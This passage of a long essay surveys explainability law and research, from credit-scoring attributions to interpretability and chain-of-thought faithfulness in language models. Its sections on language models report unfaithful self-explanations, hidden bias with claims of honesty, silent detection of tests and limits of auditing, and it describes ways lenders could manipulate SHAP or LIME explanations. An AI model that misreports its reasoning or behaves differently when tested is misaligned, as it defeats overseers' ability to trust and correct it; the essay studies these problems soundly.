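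- comprehensiveness removes those facts and checks how much that support falls
- infidelity alters the input and compares the change in the score with the change that the attributions predict

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an income below 35 or a debt above 8, and the applicant fails both tests. The explanation "Your debt was too high" does well on sufficiency, because the lender would have refused her for her debt alone, but badly on comprehensiveness, because it would still have refused her for her income if she had no debt.

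Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a common requirement that leaves several choices open, and that the justification for those choices has to come from the setting. They apply this to a US bank's proposal to select a fixed number of reasons for its credit notices by their average Shapley contribution. The rules and purposes of the notices support some of the procedure's choices but leave others unresolved. Their conclusion seems right, and it implies that a law requiring accurate reasons is incomplete until someone specifies which test of accuracy applies.

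### How a lender could hide a factor

Some early manipulations of explanations involved building a special model. SHAP and LIME both test a model on artificial inputs, many of which describe people who couldn't exist. LIME then fits a simple model to the outputs for inputs close to one person's. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this testing by building models that discriminated against real people but gave fair outputs on the artificial inputs, so the explanations looked harmless. Laberge and colleagues instead selected the reference data to make a protected feature seem unimportant.

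A lender may be able to make a feature look less important by grouping its values differently for the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with tree ensembles and US census survey data. In one task, the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 equal intervals for the explanation, without changing the model, the weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place. In some cases age moved by as many as 20 places. Putting White people in one category with Asian or Black people could reduce the importance of race almost to zero.

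Lenders prepare data in the same ways, although the experiments didn't involve loans. Analysts group ages and merge categories for innocent reasons, so a regulator would struggle to prove intent. The loan formula allows an even simpler method, since a lender that would rather write "debt" than "income" only has to choose the customer with an income of 44.

### What an explanation lets someone conclude

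Even an honest and exact explanation may reveal little about what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a family of methods that includes SHAP and models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only the attributions can't in general do better than guessing whether a small rise in a feature would raise or lower the score.

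Suppose the lender replaced "0.5 × income" with an irregular curve. A share of −10 for income would still mean that lowering income from 50 to 30 takes 10 points off the score in all. But it wouldn't show how the score changes between 30 and 35, where it might dip before it rises. This problem doesn't arise with the original formula, because every extra thousand of income adds half a point. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models like this one from their result. For other models, they recommend choosing a precise question, then running the model many times with altered inputs. In their tests, this approach could outperform more elaborate attribution methods.

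Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what the recipient of an explanation can conclude with certainty about how the model treats other cases. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the decision alone left possible. Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. If she knows only that it is a decision tree, but not how large it is, neither SHAP nor an ordinary counterfactual is informative, because a tree with enough branches can fit her explanation and still treat any finite group of other people in any way. Collecting more explanations doesn't help. If she knows that the tree has only a few levels, both methods become informative.

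The result affects whether an applicant can rely on a counterfactual. The loan formula accepts an income of 60, so it also accepts 61. A very irregular model might accept 60 and refuse 61, so an applicant who did slightly more than the letter suggested would be refused again. Even for a complex model, a counterfactual proven to be the nearest guarantees that no smaller change would have worked. But the software that lenders can use in practice searches for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest.

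These are worst-case results, and few lenders' models are likely to be as erratic as the proofs allow. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for finding bugs and exploring data. Their encouraging result for shallow trees is little help with the ensembles that lenders use. The proof works once the sample is larger than the number of outcomes the tree can have, which is eight for a tree of three levels. An ensemble of 300 trees with six levels each is equivalent to a single tree of up to 1,800 levels, which could have far more outcomes than any population has people.

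Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable or simple the model is. A lender could write, "Any income between 60 and 80 would have been enough, with everything else unchanged." A tree ensemble changes its output only at a finite number of thresholds, so the lender could check every threshold in that range. For a neural network, the lender would normally test a large sample of values.

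### The argument that full explainability is impossible

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, looks for a limit that applies to every explanation method. Rao defines an explanation as an understandable model that approximates the original, and measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs (its Kolmogorov complexity). No simpler explanation can match the original on every input. If one did, its program would also be a program for the original, so the original would be no more complex than the explanation. Rao concludes that regulators can't have all three of unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people understand, and negligible error.

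The basic theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that a simpler explanation is wrong for at least one application, which might be one that nobody will ever submit. Rao's arguments that the errors must be large are less secure. One theorem states that for a random yes-or-no function, any explanation noticeably shorter than the function itself gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. This can't be right, because a standard result on data compression implies that an explanation half as long as the function can get only about 11% wrong.

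Program length is also a doubtful measure of what people can understand. Anyone can look up a price in a list of 10,000, while an encryption program may be short and still scramble a message in a way nobody can follow.

The theorem matters even less for a single refusal. Rao points out that explaining how a model behaves near one person can be far simpler than explaining the whole model. Where the score hardly changes, a single number can explain the model's behavior. A lender can tell an applicant what income would have been enough for approval without offering her a replacement for its model.

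Rao suggests that some rules may already require the impossible. The main example is Article 13 of the AI Act, which Rao calls "possibly contradictory" for requiring both transparency and accuracy. But a loan officer can interpret a score and use it properly without having a simplified copy of the model. Rao also says that banking guidance calls for both interpretability and accuracy, which a good scorecard might provide. American notices must give the main reasons for a decision, and Article 86 requires its main elements. The EU Court expressly rejected a complex formula as an explanation. None of these laws demands a short account that reproduces every output of a complex model. Rao is right to warn against a law that requires "full explainability" and allows no error, because it would demand such an account.

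In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) warn that companies will satisfy vague legal requirements with methods that often give wrong or incomplete explanations, which would turn regulation into box-ticking. They read the American credit rule as barring lenders from using a model if nobody can isolate the main factors behind its decisions. On that reading, the law's requirement is possible to meet, and a lender that can't meet it should have chosen a different model.

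### Models readable by design

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations of black boxes in high-stakes decisions, because such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". She wants organizations to use models that people can read, such as scorecards, short lists of rules and additive models. An additive model gives each fact its own curve and adds up the results, so a chart can show how many points an income of 30 adds. For such a model, SHAP values show only what is on the chart, measured from the average. Afroogh and colleagues think post-hoc explanation is a mistake, but they don't extend their criticism to readable models.

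The main objection is that readable models may be less accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says they are fully auditable but may not capture complex signals, and that claims about their accuracy "must be tested, not assumed". Rudin's best-known evidence against this objection comes from criminal justice. On data from Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score. But COMPAS may have been easy to match, so this doesn't prove that readable models can be as accurate as the best opaque ones.

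Sudjianto and Burakov show how a lender could lose accuracy with a traditional scorecard, which gives 85% utilization the same value in a fifteen-year credit history with no late payments as in a two-year history with recent ones. A tree ensemble can treat the two differently. In their simulated data, the age of a credit history could count for or against an applicant, depending on utilization, and the measure that scorecards rely on often missed this. They built the effect into the data, so the simulation shows that such a loss is possible, not that it is common. A developer who discovered the effect could add a line for that combination and still have a readable scorecard.

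Lenders can train a scorecard and an ensemble on the same records and compare their errors on later borrowers. If the difference is negligible, the more opaque ensemble is hard to justify. If the ensemble is clearly better, it will refuse fewer people who would have repaid, which may matter more to applicants than reasons that are easier to state. The comparison should include individual cases as well as averages, since the simpler model may rank some applicants differently.

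### Which duties each model can meet

| What the lender must provide | Scorecard | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main reasons (US credit notices) | Exact, once the lender fixes the comparison | Exact or close to it, once the lender fixes the comparison | Usually an estimate |
| A change that would have reversed the decision (the EU Court's suggestion) | Anyone can work out every option | The lender can verify a change and check a whole range around it | The lender can verify a change and test a sample around it |
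| The procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | The table of points, explained in words | An account of this decision, not of the whole model | The same, with less certainty |
| The system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Yes | Yes, though reasons for the score depend on the first row | The same |

A lender that uses a tree ensemble seems able to meet the American duty if it chooses the comparison and the grouping of the data before it sees any applications. A lender that uses a neural network can take the same precautions, but it should also confirm the reasons by changing the cited facts and rerunning the model.

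The GDPR is stricter, because the explanation has to be intelligible and describe what the lender actually did with the applicant's data. A chart of SHAP values would probably not be enough. A better letter would state the data used, the main reasons for the decision relative to a described group of accepted customers, and a range of changes that the lender has tested. Such a letter seems defensible for an ensemble or a network, although no court has yet ruled on one. Sometimes the tests will fail, for instance because the decision flips back and forth as income rises. The lender then has no short explanation that is also true, so it can't rely on that model alone.

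## What interpretability research can show about language models

A lender can test a credit model from outside by changing one of the few dozen facts in an application and running the model again. A language model takes in and produces free text, so there is no short list of inputs to vary and often no single decision to explain. Two other approaches seem better suited to it. Anyone can ask the model for its reasons, and researchers can examine the numbers inside it while it works. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried both on an addition problem and got two different accounts of how the model solved it.

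### Finding features

While a language model processes text, each of its units, or neurons, produces a number called an activation. Researchers can read every activation, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

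Suppose a model had only two neurons. Text in French activates the first, text about cooking activates the second, and text about wine activates both. If both are active, the text may be about wine, or it may be a French recipe. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to sort out such mixtures. It describes the activations as a combination of features, which here means patterns of activity across many neurons, not inputs such as income. Training minimizes

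loss = (rebuilding error)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

The first term is small if the features together reproduce the activations. The second is small if few features are active at once, and λ sets its weight. When both neurons are active, the autoencoder can reproduce the activations exactly with one feature ("wine") or with two ("French" and "cooking"). It will use "wine", because the second term is smaller with one active feature than with two. If the text was a French recipe, "wine" is the wrong feature, even though the reconstruction error is zero.

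Researchers label a feature by reading text that activates it. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating and another for musical genres that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used an AI system to help label them. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

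### Tracing the steps and testing them

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. To trace this, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The replacement model uses 30 million features in place of the neurons that process information at each token. It keeps the original parts that move information between tokens. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, applies the same method to simple behaviours of an 18-layer model.

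For each prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activated which others on the way to the output. They remove connections that contribute little and group features with related meanings. The graph also contains "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, for whatever the features do not reproduce.

One of the prompts studied was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also includes a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips the "Texas" features.

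Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude, which the researchers tested by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorized a sentence about Dallas would be unlikely to respond this way. The intervention method guarantees that some of the internal effects will agree with the graph, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output.

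### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two parallel paths for adding 36 and 59, whereas most people learn to add the ones, carry the one and then add the tens. One path estimates the size of the sum. Its features respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and they activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path determines the last digit. Its features respond to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and they activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the only number ending in 5 within five of 92.

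The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like a memorized table of one-digit sums, so the popular picture of a chatbot looking things up is right about this one step. The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that contains no visible sums. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model has to predict the year volume 36 appeared. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

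The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. They traced the computation in this conversation and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums were right, while its explanation imitates descriptions of carrying in the training text.

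Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal this, because carrying is a valid way to get 95. Even a wrong answer might not help. If the model's estimate were far enough off, the sum would be wrong by ten, which is also what happens when a person forgets to carry. Telling the two methods apart would take a more specific test, such as 42 + 37. That sum involves no carrying, so a person using the school method couldn't make that mistake, but a model relying on a rough estimate still could.

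A law that accepted a model's own account of its decision as an explanation would be easy to satisfy but would do little to ensure that the account was accurate. Suppose a lender has a language model assess applications, then asks it why it refused someone. The model may write what a loan officer would typically write, such as "short employment", whether or not employment affected the result. A reason that is merely plausible satisfies neither the American credit rules nor the GDPR. To check the reason, the lender would have to change the length of employment in the application and run the altered version many times, because a model that samples its tokens at random can give different answers to the same application.

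This is one example from a small model, so it doesn't prove that such accounts are generally worthless. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposed judging explanations by whether they help predict a model's behaviour, and found that language models' explanations of themselves do help. Even if such accounts are useful on average, the one given to a particular applicant can still be wrong.

### Testing chains of thought with hints

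The model's account of carrying came after its answer, so it couldn't have influenced that answer. A chain of thought comes first and becomes part of the context for the answer, so it is more likely to describe how the model got there. Researchers often test whether it does by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

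In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Richard Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so a detailed chain of thought isn't necessarily faithful. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

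Young then gave 498 questions to 12 models with public weights, in 41,832 runs. One kind of hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list. The other five kinds were text, and models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times after reading them. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate varied with the hint and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear advantage for larger ones.

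| What the hint said about the wrong option | How often models acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These percentages vary with the test and how it is scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader. Judging the same transcripts another way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young also compared a single run with the hint to a single run without it, so a model that switched answers for some other reason would count as unfaithful. The figures are too rough to show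 how far anyone can trust a particular model, but no model acknowledged every hint that seems to have swayed it.

Most users read only the final answer, which is even less complete than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Newer models and the giraffe question

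Hint tests have become less informative because newer models often ignore the hints. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that still affect models' answers. In one test, they asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. In other runs, they swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model would send money to the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about 58%.

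In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million, then moved to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. It called 48 million "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". Claude's statements would mislead a reader who believed them, but the text still showed the estimate falling until it passed the threshold, so it was better evidence of what the model did than of why it did it. In contrast, Alibaba's Qwen models often wrote openly that they should aim for the good side.

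Companies usually show users of commercial models only a summary of the chain of thought. Betley and colleagues mostly had to work from summaries too. When they obtained the full text for Claude Opus 4.8, it was less faithful than the summaries, which sometimes left out the claims of honesty or described the threshold as an influence when the full text did not.

In a more realistic test, a user deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one asked for relevant research. One well-known study argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user already worked there. When Anthropic made the offer, 57.6% of the model's chains of thought mentioned a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI's models showed no such bias in this test. Betley and colleagues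 warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tasks on Claude models and many of the biases were small.

It is unclear why a model denies a bias. It may have no reliable access to what influences it, as in the addition example, or training may have penalized admissions. Anthropic has reported that it accidentally let training score the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes for one recent model, Claude Mythos Preview. This error probably isn't the main cause, because Claude models that it barely affected also gave unfaithful accounts. But regulation could create a similar problem, because a law that judged models by their reasoning text would give companies a reason to train that text to look good.

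The evidence that a model's written reasoning is faithful is stronger for hard tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that models may keep writing long after they have reached an answer. A model may need to write out the steps to complete a long proof, but it could probably refuse a loan without writing anything. The text may therefore be least reliable for the decisions that the law most often requires someone to explain.

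### Findings inside commercial models

Interpretability research can sometimes show what a model's text leaves out. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, describes internal signs that the model had detected a test without mentioning it in its text. According to *Section 4a*, an online digest of the card, these signs appeared in about 29% of the transcripts from audits of the model's behaviour. This matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The card also describes an experiment that suppressed these internal signs, the same kind of intervention as removing "Dallas".

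These methods recover only a small part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Amodei guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million features would be at most 3% of them. The computing required rises quickly with model size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, reports that building the features for a replacement model can take thousands of hours on specialized chips, even for a language model with 9 billion weights, and considers it intractable for the largest models. Probes, which read a single property from the activations, need less computing but give only a coarse picture.

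Sparse autoencoders also had setbacks in 2025. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards a desired behaviour, prompting and fine-tuning often worked better than interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists further defects: some features never activate, training the same autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features, and a feature that seems to stand for a concept may fail to activate in some of the cases it should cover.

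Researchers have drawn different conclusions from such results. Neel Nanda and co-authors advocate a "pragmatic" approach that solves specific problems and measures progress on them, rather than trying to reverse-engineer whole models. David Bau defends research driven by curiosity, because nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) accept the value of such research but want the field to judge its work by the decisions it makes possible and to compare its methods with simple alternatives. They report that reviewers at a 2025 workshop devoted to this aim found 21.8% of the submitted papers insufficiently actionable.

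Poor steering results matter less for explanation duties than they may seem to, because a regulator wants to know why a model behaves as it does, and a better prompt wouldn't explain that. Unstable or patchy features are a more serious problem, because two competent experts could examine the same model and disagree about what it contains.

### Amodei's two deadlines

Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably diagnoses problems even in very advanced models.

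It is too early to judge the second goal. The first looks out of reach, even if the deadline is the end of 2027, because the survey of November 2026 describes methods that can't yet cover the largest models at all. It would also be hard to confirm that the first goal had been met, since nobody knows how many problems a model has. Planted problems offer a partial test. In an exercise Amodei describes, one team gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Success with a planted flaw may not carry over to one that arose by itself.

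Amodei also writes that opacity is a legal obstacle to using AI in mortgage assessments because lenders must explain those decisions. This makes the American rule sound stricter than it is, since lenders must give accurate reasons but don't have to explain the model's internals. He is more persuasive when he argues that scans shouldn't be compulsory because nobody yet knows what such a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose how they test their models, and California has since required something close to this.

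### Proving that a mechanism is absent

People often want to know that a model does not do something, such as deceive its users or infer an applicant's gender. Orgad and colleagues write that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a logical reason why a probe can show that a model's internal states in two situations differ, but can show that they are the same only if it loses no information. If the probe's readings differ, the states must differ. If the readings are the same, the states may still differ in a way that the probe doesn't register. For example, a probe that adds two activations gives 8 for both (3, 5) and (5, 3).

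An auditor could use a probe to show that a lender's network distinguishes between men and women, but a probe that finds nothing wouldn't clear the lender. Even if the probe finds the distinction, the auditor would have to intervene on the network to test whether the network uses it.

Barez and colleagues point out that replacement models have the same limitation, because a mechanism present in the original can be missing from the replacement. They want researchers to limit their claims to what they examined. For example, a researcher might report that no mechanism for deception appeared among the highest-scoring tenth of components, rather than that none exists.

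*Position* (2026), a paper on AI audits, uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between what laws presume and what inspectors can verify. Behavioural tests can't close the gap, because a model that suppresses a tendency during a test produces the same results as a model without it. The paper counts California's SB 53 among the laws that implicitly require access to a model's internals. This reading seems strained, since the law requires developers to disclose what they did, not prove that a danger is absent. The public could still mistake a published assessment for such a proof.

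### Making findings auditable

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* is mainly concerned with whether interpretability research is useful. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) worry in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* about whether outsiders can trust the findings at all. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a neural network produced the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed. The network had learned only a kind of abstract arithmetic, so a dispute about a commercial language model could be much harder to resolve.

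Lan and colleagues propose an open platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticism at any time. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines, and a tracking system would record the assumptions and experiments that each claim depends on. The paper already lists checks that a court or regulator could ask for. If an expert testified that a lender's network infers gender from spending, the court could ask whether she used a random sample of applicants or picked the examples by hand. It could also ask whether the same method "finds" gender in a network with random weights, and whether suppressing the supposed mechanism changed any decisions. Lan and colleagues warn that passing these checks wouldn't prove a study right.

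Fazl Barez is an author of this paper, the November survey and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, so the agreement among the three is less independent than it looks. But all three were written by people who work in the field and have little to gain by understating its results.

### Explaining what an agent did

Attribution methods such as SHAP explain a single output, but an agent acts in a series of steps, each of which can depend on a web page it has read, a stored note or the result of an earlier step. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, expect companies to comply with explanation duties for agents mainly by reconstructing the inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes. They consider the chain of thought an unreliable record for auditors. For example, a log would show the stored note that led the shop agent to refuse a refund, even if the agent's reasoning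 never mentioned it.

One experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this view. They gave the coding agents Claude Code and Codex a file of questions with four answers each and asked them to pick the best answers. A single model had written all the answers, but the file randomly attributed them to four different models. The agents favoured answers attributed to more capable models, but they did not mention the names in anything they wrote for the user. When the researchers told them to load only the columns with the questions and answers, the preference disappeared. A company that logs tool calls could check whether an agent had loaded the names, without relying on the agent's own account.

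A log shows what information the agent had, but not which part affected what it did. The shop could find that out by rerunning the case several times without the note. Some problems, however, appear only in the reasoning text. Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities and let them read a clock, whose digits could supply the randomness. Some models read the clock first and then picked a rule, such as "even means the first activity", that selected the activity they had rated higher in a separate test. The log would show only that the model had checked the time.

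Records of inputs and actions are therefore a better basis than reasoning text for an explanation that someone has a legal right to. The reasoning text can still give investigators leads, so companies have good reason to keep both. Syed and colleagues note that agent logs have no standard format yet and that agents may handle private data at nearly every stage, so the logs will need protection.

### What people can expect and companies can deliver

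A chatbot asked to explain itself will give a fluent answer, but nobody can confirm that the explanation is accurate without further tests. If a user wants to know where the chatbot got a figure, the company's records may show whether a web page or document was in the context. Researchers can sometimes trace how the model produced part of an answer, but they need access to its weights and a lot of expert work. This method is therefore poorly suited to handling customer complaints, and customers who expect the developer to simply look up the reason for an answer will be disappointed.

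A lender that uses a language model should explain refusals much as it would with any other neural network. Interpretability can help it find influences that nobody thought to test, such as an inferred gender. Records of the model's input and output, and of who approved the result, can provide much of the explanation the lender will owe under Article 86 of the AI Act. A model's account of its own reasoning may suggest what to test, but it can't replace any of this.

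Developers can meet duties to disclose what they tested and found, and evidence from inside the model makes those disclosures more informative. But developers can't use that evidence to certify that a model is free of deception. If the EU's AI Office asks why a chatbot behaves a certain way, a developer can show the features it found, the effect of suppressing them and how much of the model it examined.

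## What explanations do for the people who receive them

A lender can send an applicant a faithful explanation and still leave her with a wrong idea of its model. She may read more into the explanation than it contains, or feel well informed without having read it. Nobody seems to have asked people whether they think a programmer wrote the rules, both before and after they received an explanation, so there is no direct evidence that explanations correct the misconceptions behind the demand for them. But experiments have measured how well people feel they understand a system, what they conclude from an explanation and whether they catch the system's mistakes.

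### Feeling informed

People can feel that they understand an algorithm merely because they believe an explanation is available. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2025) found this even when people never opened the explanation. They attribute this feeling of understanding to a sense of empowerment, and found that it can lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason. The effect depended partly on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm better.

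Many explanation rights apply only on request, so this finding concerns everyone who doesn't ask. A line in a refusal letter such as "You may ask how we reached this decision" could reassure them. Martens and colleagues warn that explanations may create an "illusion of accountability", and apparently even unread explanations can. Still, an applicant who trusts the lender a little more because of that line may be reasonable to do so. A duty to give reasons may discourage the lender from discriminating, as Congress hoped, and that protects her even if she never reads them. But she would be wrong to think that she now understands the model.

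Explanations that people do see also tend to increase trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate positive correlation between trust and explainability across 90 studies. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) found that explanations made people more willing to accept algorithms, mainly by improving their attitudes and secondarily by changing their beliefs. An explanation may therefore make someone more comfortable with a system without much changing what she believes about it.

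Chatbots can now write the explanations. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from methods such as SHAP, with and without a written interpretation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The interpretation raised people's sense of understanding the system by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. The people with the least experience of such charts gained most, though they are presumably the least able to spot an error in the interpretation. The study didn't test whether anyone actually understood the system better.

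### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested understanding by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees saw three explanations of why one applicant, Alex, had scored 31: a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one fact varied and the rest stayed the same. For each explanation, they answered four questions, such as which facts had mattered most and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four.

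The interviewees generally understood what each explanation showed. But when an explanation didn't contain the answer to a question, they rarely noticed, and they worked out an answer from their own assumptions. Seven of the nine thought the facts in the counterfactual explanation had mattered most in the original decision. All nine assumed that Alex's curves also applied to other applicants.

That last assumption would be correct for the three-line scorecard, but not necessarily for a neural network. Xuan and colleagues don't report what the interviewees thought was inside the model, but the interviewees' answers suggest that they pictured something like a table of fixed points. The explanations didn't correct this picture, and a tidy chart with one curve per fact may well encourage it.

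Seeing all three explanations side by side didn't reliably help. People tended to stick with the one they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm what they already believed. In a later experiment with 316 people, some received only an explanation and a brief note on what it showed. When a feature attribution contained the answer to a question, these people answered correctly 67.6% of the time. When it didn't, they recognized this only 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.4% when the curves didn't contain the answer.

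### Catching a model's mistakes

An explanation could still be useful if it helped people notice when a system is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only a black box, and the model appeared to use either two or eight facts about each apartment. Its predictions were the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

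In the first experiment, participants saw ten ordinary New York apartments and then two odd ones, including one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model made large errors on the odd ones. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's output, so they had understood the model, but they didn't follow its good predictions more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the large errors than people who saw a black box.

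A second experiment, with prices closer to the national median, had much the same result. The disadvantage did not appear in the third, where participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and it disappeared in the fourth when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that a formula gives people so much to look at that they overlook what is strange about the apartment.

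This is a problem for anyone who recommends readable models, since an eight-line formula is about as readable as a model can be. Experts can still take their time checking such a formula, which they can't do with a neural network. But a lender that shows its loan officers a scorecard shouldn't assume they will notice when the scorecard is wrong.

Explanations from chatbots can have a similar drawback. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictitious chatbot. Some answers came with supporting details that justified the answer rather than describing how the model produced it. These details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers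 when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation still made them more confident. The study seems to have been small, with about 27 participants judging by its statistics. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes larger experiments in which Steyvers and co-authors found that longer explanations made 301 people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong. It also cites evidence that explanations can help people judge when to delegate a task, if the explanations make clear how the model's reasoning differs from a person's.

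*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for such mixed results. In the experiment, 200 people classified prices with help from an AI, and explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer cases in which people gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice. But it was also linked to greater trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to hold the AI responsible for the result, both of which were linked to more such cases. An explanation can help people think critically about advice while also making them feel that they don't need to.

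### Developers who write for other developers

Part of the trouble may lie with the people who write the explanations. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) studied 124 graduate students, most of whom had some work experience as software engineers or data scientists. The students had a task, designed to take about eight hours, in which they explained a hypothetical smartphone device. The device checks images of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and grades the disease from 0 to 4. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes.

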